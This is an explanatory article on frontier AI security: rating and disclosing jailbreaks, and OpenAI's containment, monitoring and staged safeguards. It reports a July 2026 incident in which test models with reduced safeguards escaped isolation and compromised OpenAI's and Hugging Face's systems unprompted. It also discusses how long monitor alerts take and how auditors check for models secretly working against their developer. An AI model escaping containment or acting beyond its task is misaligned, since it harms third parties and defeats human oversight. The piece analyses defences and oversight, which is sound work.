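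The moving baseline is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it brings back the problem with marginal risk. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models. It found reliable ways past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers can cheaply get dangerous help from the first two, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help from a better-protected model adds little risk. That model's developer could correctly give the jailbreak a low rating while the public remained in danger. FAR.AI draws a related conclusion, that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can access.

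A rating also covers only the jailbreaks that someone has found. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so the model had at least one weakness despite its clean result in FAR.AI's tests. The article recommends that developers give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find.

The article also describes how the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak with only a narrow use. A shared scale might not have changed that decision, but it would have let Anthropic and the government argue about specifics, such as capability gain, instead of whether the jailbreak was "serious".

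The draft covers only cyberattacks, although a failed filter could do more lasting damage in biology. Filter failures in biology would also be harder to score, because testers can often check whether an attack program works but can't safely check whether a pathogen would spread. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scores before then.

### The July 2026 incident

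The developer also needs protection from its own models, especially during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

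When a model is tested with reduced safeguards, preventing harm depends more on isolating the test. If the isolation fails, the test can cause the harm whose risk it was meant to measure. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but the company may find out only by testing that a model has reached it, so it needs strong containment before it knows the result.

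Relying on one barrier is especially risky when a company runs many tests. If isolation holds in 9,999 of every 10,000 runs and the company does 50,000 runs a month, a model would escape about five times a month. A second barrier that independently stopped 95% of those escapes would reduce them to about one every four months. The benefit would be smaller if a model skilled enough to pass the first barrier was also unusually good at passing the second.

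OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on isolation alone. It paused some of its work and, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, organised its new safeguards around alignment, monitoring and security measures that limit what a model can reach. These safeguards can fail in different ways. A well-aligned model won't try to escape its isolated environment, security measures may stop one that does, and monitoring gives people a chance to intervene if those measures fail.

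### OpenAI's three stages

In November, OpenAI described three stages in a model's life, each with different protections. The description shows where OpenAI now expects to rely mainly on security.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet in frontier training | Containment |
| Internal use | Possibly the wider internet, staff messages, code and company systems | Alignment, limits on the surrounding systems, close monitoring |
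| External release | Whatever customers connect it to | Protections against both misuse and misalignment at scale |

During research, OpenAI may know little about how a new model behaves, so it makes sense to rely mainly on containment. Containment has to loosen once staff use the model for real work, because the model needs to read the company's code to help much with it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account, explains that the company then relies more on alignment and monitoring, and watches especially for models that bypass restrictions or send sensitive information to unauthorised places. After release, the company also has to deal with millions of outside users, some of whom want to cause harm.

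The move from research to internal use is a weak point. Engineers can't test a model's intentions as directly as they can test a barrier by attacking it, and a model may behave well in isolation because it has had few chances to do anything else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Catching the failures inside the company was much better than catching them after release, but the staff who used the model had already been exposed to some of the risk.

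According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI designed its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. IT之家 reports that a separate control can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If people wait for the alert before giving that order, the model might have half an hour to act, so detection and human judgement probably matter more than making the control faster.

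OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The risk decision would then come earlier, at a stage where it depends heavily on containment. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make the arguments in these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

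Outsiders still have little basis for judging whether the new protections work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will assess whether the safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developer. Their reports are not out yet. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

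### Why neither practice can replace the other

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Cyber shows that neither practice is enough on its own. Even with perfect access controls, OpenAI would have to decide whether to approve a foreign power company, a defence contractor or a two-person security firm, and whether to offer a model this good at breaking into software to any customer.

Even if OpenAI vetted its customers perfectly, a criminal could still steal one customer's login details. The criminal would then have the same model as the customer, and the vetting would do nothing to prevent its misuse.
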